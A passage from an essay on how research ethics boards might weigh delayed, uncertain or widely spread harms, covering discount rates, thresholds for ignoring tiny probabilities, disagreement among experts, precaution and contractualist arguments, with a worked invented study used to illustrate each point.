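If growth continues, later generations will be better off than we are, and it may seem unfair to ask poorer people today to make sacrifices for them. The economist William Nordhaus used this argument to support a high η. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, replied with a colleague that a high η has startling implications for redistribution today. In their example, quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, η is 3 and one person has a fifth of another's resources. An extra pound is then worth 125 times as much to the poorer person, so a transfer would be worthwhile even if more than 99 per cent of the money were lost on the way. Anyone who would oppose such transfers today can't consistently use such a strong dislike of inequality to justify discounting the future.

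Parfit objected that even if people in the future are richer on average, some of them will be no better off than we are, or worse off. It would be wrong to discount the harm to them just because others alive at the time are better off. Beard and Kaczmarek respond that the rich of the future should be mainly responsible for helping their poor contemporaries, since they can do so more easily than we can. That is plausible for poverty, but rich contemporaries can't restore the life of someone killed by a study.

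A separate argument, based on opportunity cost, starts from the fact that invested money grows. At a return of 3 per cent, someone who expects to pay £1 million in damages in 50 years needs to set aside only £228,000 now. HM Treasury based its discount rate on this idea until 2003, using the return that money could have earned in the private sector.

The argument works for damage that money can repair, such as a flooded building, as long as someone sets the money aside. Victims gain nothing from money that could have been set aside but wasn't. And no fund can compensate people who have died. It could save other people instead, but whether that would make the deaths acceptable is a moral question that the rate of return doesn't help answer.

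### The chance that a remedy comes first

When a harm is 50 years away, people have 50 years to find a way to prevent it. Sandman and Liliemark, who compare how Sweden and Norway set priorities in health care, consider this the strongest reason to treat a later illness as less severe. But they think a single yearly discount rate would reflect it poorly, because prospects differ between diseases. Gene therapies, cell therapies and immunotherapies are developing quickly for cancers and rare diseases, while progress looks less likely for psychiatric illness and for ALS, a fatal disease of the motor nerves. Some dangers may grow, for example if more bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Sandman and Liliemark would judge each disease separately over short periods, but they think a more general discount might be acceptable over long ones.

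The chance of a remedy makes a harm less likely, so it belongs in the estimate of the harm's probability. If a board also raises its discount rate for that reason, it counts the chance of a remedy twice.

For instance, suppose the danger in the invented study is a slow-acting germ. The chance that it escapes and infects 100,000 people is 1 in 4,000, and there is a 60 per cent chance that medicine will find a complete cure before anyone dies. The chance of 100,000 deaths is then 40 per cent of 1 in 4,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is 10 deaths, a figure that already accounts for the possible cure. A member of the board then proposes a discount rate of 1.85 per cent, because "in 50 years they'll probably have a cure". That rate leaves 40 per cent of the weight after 50 years. It cuts the harm from 10 deaths to 4 and the benefit from 5 lives to about 4.2, so the board approves a study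 it would otherwise have rejected.

Likewise, the estimated benefit of 5 lives saved should already allow for the chance that another discovery would save those people without this study.

Economists sometimes deliberately include probabilities in δ. Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for unrelated reasons, leaving nobody to benefit or suffer. At that rate, a harm 50 years away keeps about 95 per cent of its weight. Mintz-Woo extends the idea to other events that would make the choice under review irrelevant. For climate policy, he adds small chances that people will have left the Earth or found a way to live unaffected by the climate. These additions bring his sample rate to 0.12 per cent, though he calls the numbers tentative.

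Parfit objected that a rate like this misstates what we believe. We think later harms are less likely, but using the rate implies that they are less important. Mintz-Woo answers that the rate is only a way of calculating present value and is compatible with a future person's wellbeing mattering fully when the time comes. The philosopher John Broome would rather list the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal and give the same answer, but says his shortcut spares analysts the difficult job of valuing extinction. He also warns that the rate must leave out anything the model already includes, or analysts will count it twice.

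The shortcut is reasonable in a climate model with many effects, but a board considering one serious harm can estimate the probability directly and see what the estimate depends on. The shortcut also fails if the study itself might contribute to human extinction. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, only the background risk can justify a discount, and any risk a decision creates should count against it. Otherwise, the possible harm from a more dangerous study would be discounted more.

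Readers can easily lose track of what a discount rate includes. Freeman and Groom note that the Treasury's 1 per cent for catastrophic risk was supposed to cover existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, but the share for each was not specified. They recommend removing obsolescence from the discount rate and including it in the estimates of a project's costs and benefits.

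### Discounting lives in the same way as money

In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin gave a different reason for discounting health effects. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 10 lives, or £100,000 a life. If analysts discount money at 3 per cent but don't discount lives, delaying the programme by a year reduces its cost to about £97,000 a life, and delaying it by 50 years reduces it to about £23,000. Waiting always looks better, so the programme never starts. If analysts discount lives at the same rate as money, the cost per life stays the same and waiting has no advantage.

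Health services can face a version of this choice. Lloyd discusses a state health provider that could save more people with the same budget if it waited ten years for a drug's patent to expire, but today's patients would not get the drug.

Keeler and Cretin identify a real problem for anyone who decides when to spend a health budget. Their argument is less useful to a review board, which normally decides whether a particular study may go ahead. They also assume that the monetary value of health stays constant. Sandman and Liliemark note that other writers have questioned this assumption. If people will pay more to save a life as they get richer, analysts should discount lives more slowly than money.

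The argument requires only that lives and money be discounted at the same rate. It doesn't settle what that rate should be when a board compares lives with lives. The invented case involves no money, and a board treats the 5 lives and the 10 expected deaths alike whether it discounts both at 3 per cent or discounts neither.

### People who would not otherwise have been born

Research can also change who its later victims are. A person exists only because her parents conceived her when they did, so anything that changes how people spend their days can change which children they have. A successful study may alter the treatments, jobs and journeys of millions of people, and after 50 years many of those alive might not have existed without it. Suppose the study then causes one of these people to die at 30. If her life was worth living, we can't say the study left her worse off, because without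 it she would never have lived. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

According to Lloyd, the philosopher Duncan Purves defends discounting the costs of some public policies because later costs are more likely to fall on people who owe their existence to the policy and have some reason to be glad of it. Purves limits the argument to policies that won't leave anyone with a life not worth living.

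At most, the argument weakens the complaint that some later victims could make. It doesn't apply to people who were alive when the board approved the study, and in the invented case that includes every victim over 50. For the others, a board can compare outcomes instead of complaints. Suppose one policy leads to 100,000 people who die at 30, and another to a different 100,000 people who live to 80. Neither policy makes anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the second is clearly better. Parfit himself thought it made no moral difference whether the same people would exist in both outcomes.

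Some philosophers disagree because they think an act can be wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. They would then have to treat distant benefits the same way. If a child owes both her existence and her good health to a study, the study has not made her better off, because she would not exist without it. This view may therefore exclude some of the benefits of research to later generations along with some of the harms.

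### Rates in use

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about discounting partly because they had different aims in choosing a rate. Stern chose his δ on ethical grounds. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, his overall rate was 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus wanted his model to match the returns people get on investments, and in 2007 he used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2. With growth of 2 per cent, his overall rate was 5.5 per cent.

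The invented study fails at Stern's overall rate and passes at Nordhaus's. But those rates are for discounting consumption. Growing wealth is no reason to discount deaths, and if we therefore keep only δ, the study fails with either economist's value. The result is close with Nordhaus's, at 4.8 expected deaths against 4.3 lives saved.

Official American guidance for analysing regulations again uses discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced both with a single rate of 2 per cent, which fell further for distant effects. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* traces the return to the older rates to an executive order by President Trump, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the formal change to February 2025. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the budget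 director (Vought, 2025), also restored the 1992 version of separate guidance on federal programmes. A board that applied any of these three rates directly to deaths would approve the invented study.

The British government has lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, as the University of York (2026) reports. Freeman and Groom had recommended 3 per cent for the first 30 years, falling to 2.5 per cent after that and to 2.25 per cent after 75 years, because growth may be persistently slower in the long run. They don't recommend a standard rate for effects more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones.

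They also recommend a lower rate, starting at 1.5 per cent, for projects that protect society against disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, because these projects help most when people are poorest and extra money is worth most to them. Refusing a study that might start a pandemic is similar in some ways to such a project, but this reason for a lower rate applies to the economic damage from a pandemic and not directly to the deaths.

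Governments set these rates for public spending and regulation, not for ethics committees. But for projects that affect several generations, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials report the undiscounted effects over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An ethics committee could usefully do the same without choosing a rate, by recording the deaths that a study may cause or prevent, with their dates and probabilities.

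## Lower weight because the evidence is thin

A committee can usually say roughly when a long-delayed harm would occur, but often finds it much harder to say how likely the harm is. A speculative harm is not necessarily improbable. A ticket in a raffle with 10,000 tickets and one winner has a small chance of winning, and that chance is known exactly. If a laboratory has just built a virus that nobody has studied, however, the chance that it can spread between people might be one in 10,000 or one in three.

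Decision theorists call the raffle a case of risk and the virus a case of uncertainty. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a worse situation, which he calls "great uncertainty". People may also not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust or how to value the outcomes. His example is nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines that nobody knew how to build. An exact figure from an expert doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that experts have made mistakes before, so anyone not fully convinced by their figure is still deciding under uncertainty.

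### Why boards might ignore guesses

Someone can think up a disaster in a minute, but showing that it won't happen may take years. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which have the form "A can lead to B, B is bad, so we should not do A". People can construct an unlimited number of these arguments, since any new treatment might have a lethal side effect that nobody predicted, and almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson cites an example from Michael King and his co-authors, in which a chemical made in a laboratory might conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer. Banning the making of new chemicals for that reason would also end the development of new drugs.

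A board hears only a few of these possibilities, and the selection isn't random. If one side of a dispute is richer or more passionate, most of the scenarios the board hears will support that side. The board also has few ways to check them. Swedish committees often lacked adequate information even about immediate harms to laboratory animals.

Time spent on speculative risks is also time taken from other harms. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) calls ethical concern a scarce resource and describes how people waste it. They start with a technology that might be possible, such as a machine that reads minds, then lose sight of the "if" and treat a problem it would raise, such as how to protect the privacy of our thoughts, as one that needs attention now. A board reviewing a brain implant could spend its meeting on mind-reading and never ask whether the implant might change the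 patient's personality, which Hansson considers a realistic concern because other brain operations are known to do so.

These are good reasons for a board to limit the time it spends on guesses, but they don't show that a death matters less when its probability is hard to estimate. They do bear on the probability itself. If an opponent of a study would have described a disaster whether or not it was likely, the description is very weak evidence that the disaster will happen. A board can correct its estimate by lowering it for this reason, but if it then also discounts the harm as speculative, it counts the weak evidence twice.

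### Telling idle scenarios from serious ones

Hansson doesn't think a board should always reject a mere possibility argument. Suppose a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he would be wise to listen because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down.

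Hansson proposes two tests for harder cases. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For instance, tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ might be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. The possible poisoning is then not enough to stop the research, nor is the possible cure enough to justify it if the two effects matter equally.

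The test of alternative causes is whether the harm would be just as plausible without the action. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but Hansson replies that any useful new technology could produce such a divide, including whatever would receive the money instead. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism fails for a similar reason. Studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. It is conceivable that the vaccine causes autism, but just as conceivable that it prevents autism, or that something unrelated, such as riding merry-go-rounds, causes it.

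The second test fits well with expected harm, because the decision depends on how much the study changes the probability of a harm. If a war is equally likely whether a board approves or refuses a study, it doesn't affect the decision, however terrible it would be. The board can therefore leave out a huge number of scenarios without reducing the weight of any harm.

The danger that troubled the Wisconsin board does not cancel out, because a monkey's liver can carry a monkey virus into a patient and refusing the transplant removes that route. The operation might also lead to transplants that save thousands of people, which makes the test of alternative effects harder to settle, but the board would at least have two specific possibilities to compare.

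For possibilities that pass the tests, Hansson suggests three signs of seriousness: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems. A new infection from an animal organ could have all three, since people might have no immunity to it and it could spread anywhere for decades. Novelty makes past safety a weaker guide, but it doesn't itself make a harm likely. The signs are therefore better as reasons to investigate a harm than as evidence that it will occur.

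Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, combines all this in a five-step procedure. Reviewers look for possibilities that point in different directions, ask scientists to specify or refute them, apply the two tests, and judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Finally, they look for a course of action that they could defend afterwards, however events turn out.

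The procedure depends on judgements that people can dispute, as Hansson's own example of insect-sized flying robots shows. An army could use the robots to attack, but also to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. Terrorists could use them too, although the robots might also make terrorists easier to find. Hansson's tests require opponents to state their assumptions but don't guarantee an answer, and he leaves this case unresolved.

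A scenario can also be useful without being likely. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) separates speculative ethics, which uses "what if?" questions to test ideas, from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic foresight. In earlier work he imagined a cheap, perfectly safe pill that makes people behave far more morally, and argued that even this pill would not easily solve climate change. That argument doesn't depend on anyone making the pill. But a review board has to decide how to handle a real study, so it mostly needs foresight.

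### When experts disagree by a factor of a thousand

Suppose that the danger in the invented study passes both tests, but experts disagree about its probability. One puts the chance of 100,000 deaths at 1 in a million, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then 0.1 deaths on the first estimate and 100 on the second, against 5 lives saved. The board's decision depends on how it combines them:

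| How the board combines the estimates | Probability of the disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the lower estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Takes the geometric mean | about 1 in 32,000 | 3.2 |
| Spreads its belief evenly over the orders of magnitude | about 1 in 6,900 | 14.5 |
| Takes the arithmetic mean | about 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| Uses the higher estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is correct if the experts are equally likely to be right, because the board then faces an even chance of 100 expected deaths and an even chance of 0.1. Almost all of the mean comes from the higher estimate. To approve the study, the board would have to be about 95 per cent sure that the lower estimate was right.

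To get the geometric mean, the board multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root. The result is the middle of the range, counting in factors of ten, and it leads the board to approve. People who combine forecasts sometimes prefer the geometric mean because one alarmist can't raise it as far as an ordinary average. But one optimist can lower it drastically, and a single expert who answers "zero" makes it zero. The geometric mean is a reasonable guess at the middle of the range, but expected harm is an average over the possibilities, which lies well above the middle when the estimates span several orders of magnitude.

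Uncertainty about the probability can therefore increase the expected harm. If everyone agrees that the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 10 deaths. If the board instead thinks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely, one ten times higher and the other ten times lower, the expected harm rises to about 50 deaths. Thin evidence lowers the expected harm only when it gives the board a reason to doubt the higher estimates in particular, for example because their author assumed that a germ could survive in air and experiments show that it can't.

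A poorly known probability is also worth investigating. If the two experts are equally likely to be right and the board has to decide now, it should refuse the study and forgo the 5 lives it would save. But if a further test could reveal which expert was right, the board would approve the study half the time, and when it did, the expected net gain would be 4.9 lives. The test is therefore worth about 2.5 lives on average, if the test itself is safe. No such test could help with the raffle, because its odds are already known.

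### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers think we should ignore a possibility altogether if its probability is below some threshold. They are mainly worried about tiny chances of enormous gains or losses. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses a thought experiment known as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain that he is lying. If your doubts make the offer a bad bet, he can promise more days until the expected gain exceeds the price.

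A review board could face the same trick in reverse. An objector might claim that a study has a 1 in a trillion chance of ending humanity. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the expected harm is about 0.008 deaths, which is trivial compared with saving 5 lives. But the objector may add that extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives. The expected loss is then 10,000 lives, and he can increase it by imagining a longer future. If boards accepted such arguments at face value, whoever described the largest disaster could determine their decisions.

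In the eighteenth century, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities. According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith argues that a rational person may ignore them, while Bradley Monton argues that we should. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating them as zero however much is at stake.

The proposal needs a threshold, and the suggested ones differ enormously. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, a danger that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. A board using Monton's threshold would still have to count the objector's 1 in a trillion, while one using Buffon's would dismiss it, along with a 1 in 11,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Buffon's reason for his figure concerns a man's risk to his own life,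 so it doesn't show that a board may ignore the same chance of killing everyone in a city.

A threshold also gives strange results for risks just above and below it. Suppose a board ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. One study has a 1 in 990 chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 1,010 chance of killing a billion. The board would count about 1 expected death against the first study and none against the second, although the second has nearly a million expected deaths.

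*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty is much more general. In its story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, then for one worth 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and cuts the chance of winning by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, because the chance of getting anything has fallen below 1 in a billion trillion.

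Anyone who evaluates gambles with tiny probabilities and enormous prizes must accept one of three unattractive positions. The first is timidity, which means sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Ignoring risks below a probability threshold is a form of timidity. The second is recklessness, which means giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one. This is nearly what Hayden Wilkinson calls fanaticism. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar puzzle for harms and think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend there.

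Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. Suppose a board ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, and a study has a 1 in 500 chance of releasing a germ, through any of ten equally likely faults. The board will count the risk if it treats the release as one event, but if it lists the faults separately, each has a chance of about 1 in 5,000 and the board will ignore them all. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) makes this objection to ignoring remote possibilities.

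Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting, in which people rank outcomes from worst to best and use the extreme ends only to break ties. The ten faults would then count together, because they lead to equally bad results. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of this kind either still produces fanatical verdicts or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### A hundred small risks together

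The most serious problem for research review is that small risks add up. Suppose 100 boards each use a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and each reviews a study that carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Every board ignores the danger. The chance that at least one disaster follows is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent. That is ten times the threshold that every board used. The studies together are expected to save 500 lives and cost 1,000, yet every board records a benefit of 5 lives and no deaths.

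Kosonen gives two examples in which tiny chances add up to a large one. In the first, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd, which thrills everyone for a few seconds. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. In the second, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance and does nothing, the asteroid hits the Earth, although the systems together would almost certainly have stopped it.

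If boards instead applied the threshold to all their studies together, a 1 in 10,000 risk would count when 99 other boards approved similar studies but might not count when only this board did. The study would be equally dangerous in both cases. Boards also rarely know what other boards are approving, and a board doesn't need to know this to count 10 expected deaths against its own study.

A cut-off based on expected harm would be safer than one based on probability alone. If each board ignored only risks totalling less than 0.01 expected deaths, 100 boards together would overlook less than one expected death. This could save time on trivial risks, but it wouldn't answer an objector who keeps imagining a larger disaster.

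Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different defence, based on the limits of evidence. We often lack the evidence to distinguish one very small probability from another, so we may not be able to justify a definite figure for a very improbable outcome, and sometimes we have good reason to round the figure down to zero. This is more plausible than a fixed threshold, particularly in the case of the objector, who had no evidence for the figure of 1 in a trillion. It doesn't help much with the invented study, because if we can't distinguish 1 in a million from zero, we may not be able to distinguish it from 1 in 1,000 either, and at 1 in 1,000 the harm is far larger than the benefit.

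### Giving uncertain harms more weight

Many people dislike unknown probabilities, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if fewer than 30 balls were black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if more than 30 were black. No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the major challenges to the theory that rational people maximise expected utility.

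Someone averse to ambiguity might judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. For the invented study that is 1 in 1,000, so the board would count 100 expected deaths and refuse approval. But under this rule the board's decision depends on the most pessimistic expert. If a third expert says 1 in 10, the expected harm becomes 10,000 deaths, even if nobody else finds the figure credible. The board would still need a way to decide which estimates belong in the range.

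The precautionary principle also favours caution when probabilities are unknown, but people use the name for many different rules. Stephen Gardiner gave it a precise form in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. His rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that this option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes most invented disasters.

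This version is narrower than its critics often assume. The invented study meets the condition about probabilities, since the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and 100,000 deaths would be unacceptable. But the board would presumably care a lot about saving 5 lives, so Gardiner's conditions don't clearly hold. They would hold more easily if the same danger came from a study whose only benefit was a slightly cheaper laboratory test.

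The main objection to the precautionary principle is that refusing research can be dangerous too. A study of a virus might start an epidemic, but it might also produce the vaccine that stops one. If a board considers only the worst result of one decision, it will choose the other. Daniel Steel, another defender of the principle, therefore requires a board to use the same standard of evidence when deciding whether to act against the possible epidemic and against the danger of having no vaccine. If the principle then counts against both approval and refusal, it can't justify either, and the board has to compare the dangers.

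Precautions can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently banned men who have sex with men from donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. After better tests made a lifetime ban unnecessary, quite a few countries shortened it to 12 months. But when Hansson wrote in 2020, many still had the lifetime ban, which gave no additional protection and contributed to a shortage of donors. A board that refuses a study because of an unknown danger could reduce this problem by naming the evidence that would change its decision and setting a date to review it.

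### Caution on behalf of future people

Another argument for extra weight draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) gives her example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave some pain in either case. Buchak would use ice unless a pulled muscle was very unlikely. We can't ask future people how they feel about risk, so she would be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect them.

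Her theory makes this caution precise. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add the gain from each outcome over the next-worst one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes count for more. In the invented study, with the original probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of avoiding the disaster is 0.9999. Its square is about 0.9998, so the disaster gets a weight of about 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, and the 10 expected deaths count as about 20.

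This could change a close decision. A board that took the geometric mean of the experts' estimates would count about 3 expected deaths and approve the study, but with the squared function it would count about 6 and reject it. Still, doubling the count is a small adjustment when the probability is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Much stronger caution may also be unreasonable by Buchak's standard. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit, and the squared function already gives the worse half three times as much weight.

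Richard Pettigrew applies a refined version of Buchak's principle to humanity's future, which could go very well or terribly badly. In his simplified model, people who want to maximise total wellbeing but are cautious enough about risk should support voluntary human extinction. He offers this disturbing conclusion as a reason to distrust such reasoning.

Mogensen questions whether following the principle respects the people at risk. Suppose two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and we can toss a coin that will give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total rises from 10 to 11 whichever way the coin lands, so someone who applies caution to the total sees no risk and tosses it. But each person faces an even chance of ending up with 0. With the squared function, the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather keep their 5.

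To respect people's attitudes to risk, we would have to evaluate the gamble separately for each person before adding up the results. Mogensen argues that this method may fail when our choices affect who will exist, as they do over long periods. Applying caution to the total avoids that problem, but then we can't justify the caution as respect for each person's attitude. The argument is therefore stronger for living people whose views we don't know than for people not yet born.

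### From speculative to countable

A board can count a harm without knowing its precise probability, but it needs a credible account of how the study could cause the harm and a reason to think that refusing the study would make the harm less likely. The account should be specific enough for a specialist to find a mistake in it. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. The claim was specific enough for chemists to examine, and they soon showed that the substance did not exist.

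The larger the possible harm, the less evidence a board should require before it asks for an investigation, because a mistake would do more damage. But the board still needs some evidence, because an objector who raises the possible death toll from 100,000 to a billion has given no further reason to believe that the deaths will happen.

Past safety is useful evidence only when there is enough of it. If a procedure has been run n times without a disaster, and the runs are independent and alike, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of a disaster per run is about 3/n. In the invented study, the expected deaths equal the 5 lives saved when that probability is 1 in 20,000. A board relying on past safety alone would therefore need about 60,000 uneventful runs to be confident the risk was below that level. For a harm that takes 50 years to appear, only runs at least 50 years old would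 count.

Boards will rarely have such a record, but they can often find evidence about the separate steps that would lead to the harm. For a germ that might escape and kill people decades later, records of laboratory accidents may give a range for the chance of escape, and animal experiments may give a range for how easily the germ spreads. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of escape between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance that an escaped germ then kills 100,000 people between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, puts the chance of those deaths between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which means 1 to 100 expected deaths. The range is wide, but both ends rest on evidence that the board can check, so the board should count the harm.

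## Lower weight because the harm is spread out or depends on others

A board can give little weight even to an imminent, well-documented harm. In the field experiment that would expose 100,000 neighbours to a pollutant, toxicologists may know exactly what the pollutant does, and the release may be due tomorrow. A board member may still say that a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is too small for any one neighbour to worry about. The member may also say that if a company later copies the method and pollutes a whole region, the company is to blame. Neither argument relies on delay or weak evidence, so each needs its own defence.

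### Small losses and small chances

In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) described five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Three of them involve ignoring something small: a small chance, a small effect on each of very many people, or an effect that nobody can perceive. He thought these mistakes mattered more than they used to, because most people once lived in small communities and could affect only a few others, but now one act can slightly affect millions. Anyone who looks only for victims with an obvious grievance will overlook that kind of harm.

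Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, discussed small chances using the example of an American presidential election. On one estimate, a single vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. But the result would affect 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to one American. Voting was worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting. He also wrote that someone may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk that an act will kill one person, but most of us would not call a nuclear engineer irrational for considering the same risk of killing a million.

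He adapted a case about small effects from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Many wounded men lie in a desert, and each of many donors has a pint of water. If the donors carry their pints separately, much of the water will evaporate, so they pour it all into a cart. Every man then gets more to drink, but each pint adds only a drop to each man's share. If a drop counts for nothing, every donor has wasted a pint, even though together they chose the best way to help.

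Harms too small to notice can add up to a serious harm, though some people reply that a harm nobody can notice is no harm at all. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. After the last press, all the victims are in agony, so the presses cannot all have left them feeling exactly as before. On average, each press adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand people, which is as much pain in total as inflicting the full agony on one person. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore such acts but finds Parfit's arguments highly questionable, including his claim that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice.

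Boards can usually avoid that dispute, because most of the imperceptible harms in research are small chances of perceptible ones. If a chemical slightly raises the blood pressure of a million people, none of them will feel it, but some will have strokes they would not otherwise have had.

Parfit later compared a year of life for one person with a minute for each of many others, and the comparison also applies to harms. Suppose that in a town of just over a million people, each study adds a year to one resident's life and takes a minute from everyone else's. A board that treats a minute as nothing will approve every such study. After one study for each resident, everyone has gained a year and lost about 1.9 years. If a minute lost to the first study matters as much as a minute lost to the last, the first study also did more harm than good.

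Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, argues that it is appropriate to ignore many small risks. Someone who goes for a walk may trip, while staying at home slightly raises the risk of heart disease. Nobody can weigh every such risk, which is a good reason for someone deciding whether to walk to ignore them, but a weaker reason for a board, because it meets to weigh risks and can calculate the neighbours' ten expected deaths with one multiplication.

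### Many weak claims against a strong one

The most developed defence of giving less weight to small, scattered losses comes from contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if no principle permitting it could be justified to everyone affected. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one and don't add them up. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many people are watching. No viewer's complaint comes close to his, so we should help him however many viewers there are.

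A board might reason in the same way about a study that would save a dying patient but reduce the value of a million homes by £5 each. The total loss is £5 million, more than most health services would spend to save one life, but no homeowner's complaint is comparable to the patient's. In this case, a contractualist would give the homeowners' losses no weight against the patient's life.

The benefits of research, like some of its harms, are usually spread across many people. A slightly better drug for high blood pressure, for example, lowers each future patient's risk a little. A review board that ignored losses because they are small would have to ignore these gains too, and could then hardly justify any serious risk to the volunteers who test the drug.

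Parfit objected that refusing to add up different people's gains and losses can also favour the wrong people. It would be wrong to take a dollar from each of a billion poor people to give a billion dollars to someone already rich, even though the rich person gains far more than any poor person loses. He preferred to add up gains and losses while giving extra weight to people who are badly off. On this view, Jones outweighs a huge number of comfortable viewers, but not an unlimited number.

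Contractualists disagree about small risks of death. Some judge each person's complaint before anyone knows who will be hurt (ex ante), and scale it by that person's chance of being hurt. Suppose an experiment would release a pollutant that gives each of 100,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but would certainly save one named patient who would otherwise die. On this view, the patient's complaint against stopping the release is 10,000 times as strong as any neighbour's complaint against going ahead, so the experiment may proceed, although about ten neighbours will die to save one patient.

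Others judge complaints by how things will turn out (ex post). Some neighbours will almost certainly die, and each of them will have as strong a complaint as the patient. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break a tie between equally strong complaints, so on this view the board should refuse.

The ex ante version is more convincing when the people at risk also benefit. A vaccine might kill one child in a million but protect each child from a much greater danger. If ten million children receive it, it will almost certainly kill some of them, yet every parent has good reason to accept it beforehand. People living near a field experiment get no comparable benefit from bearing its risk.

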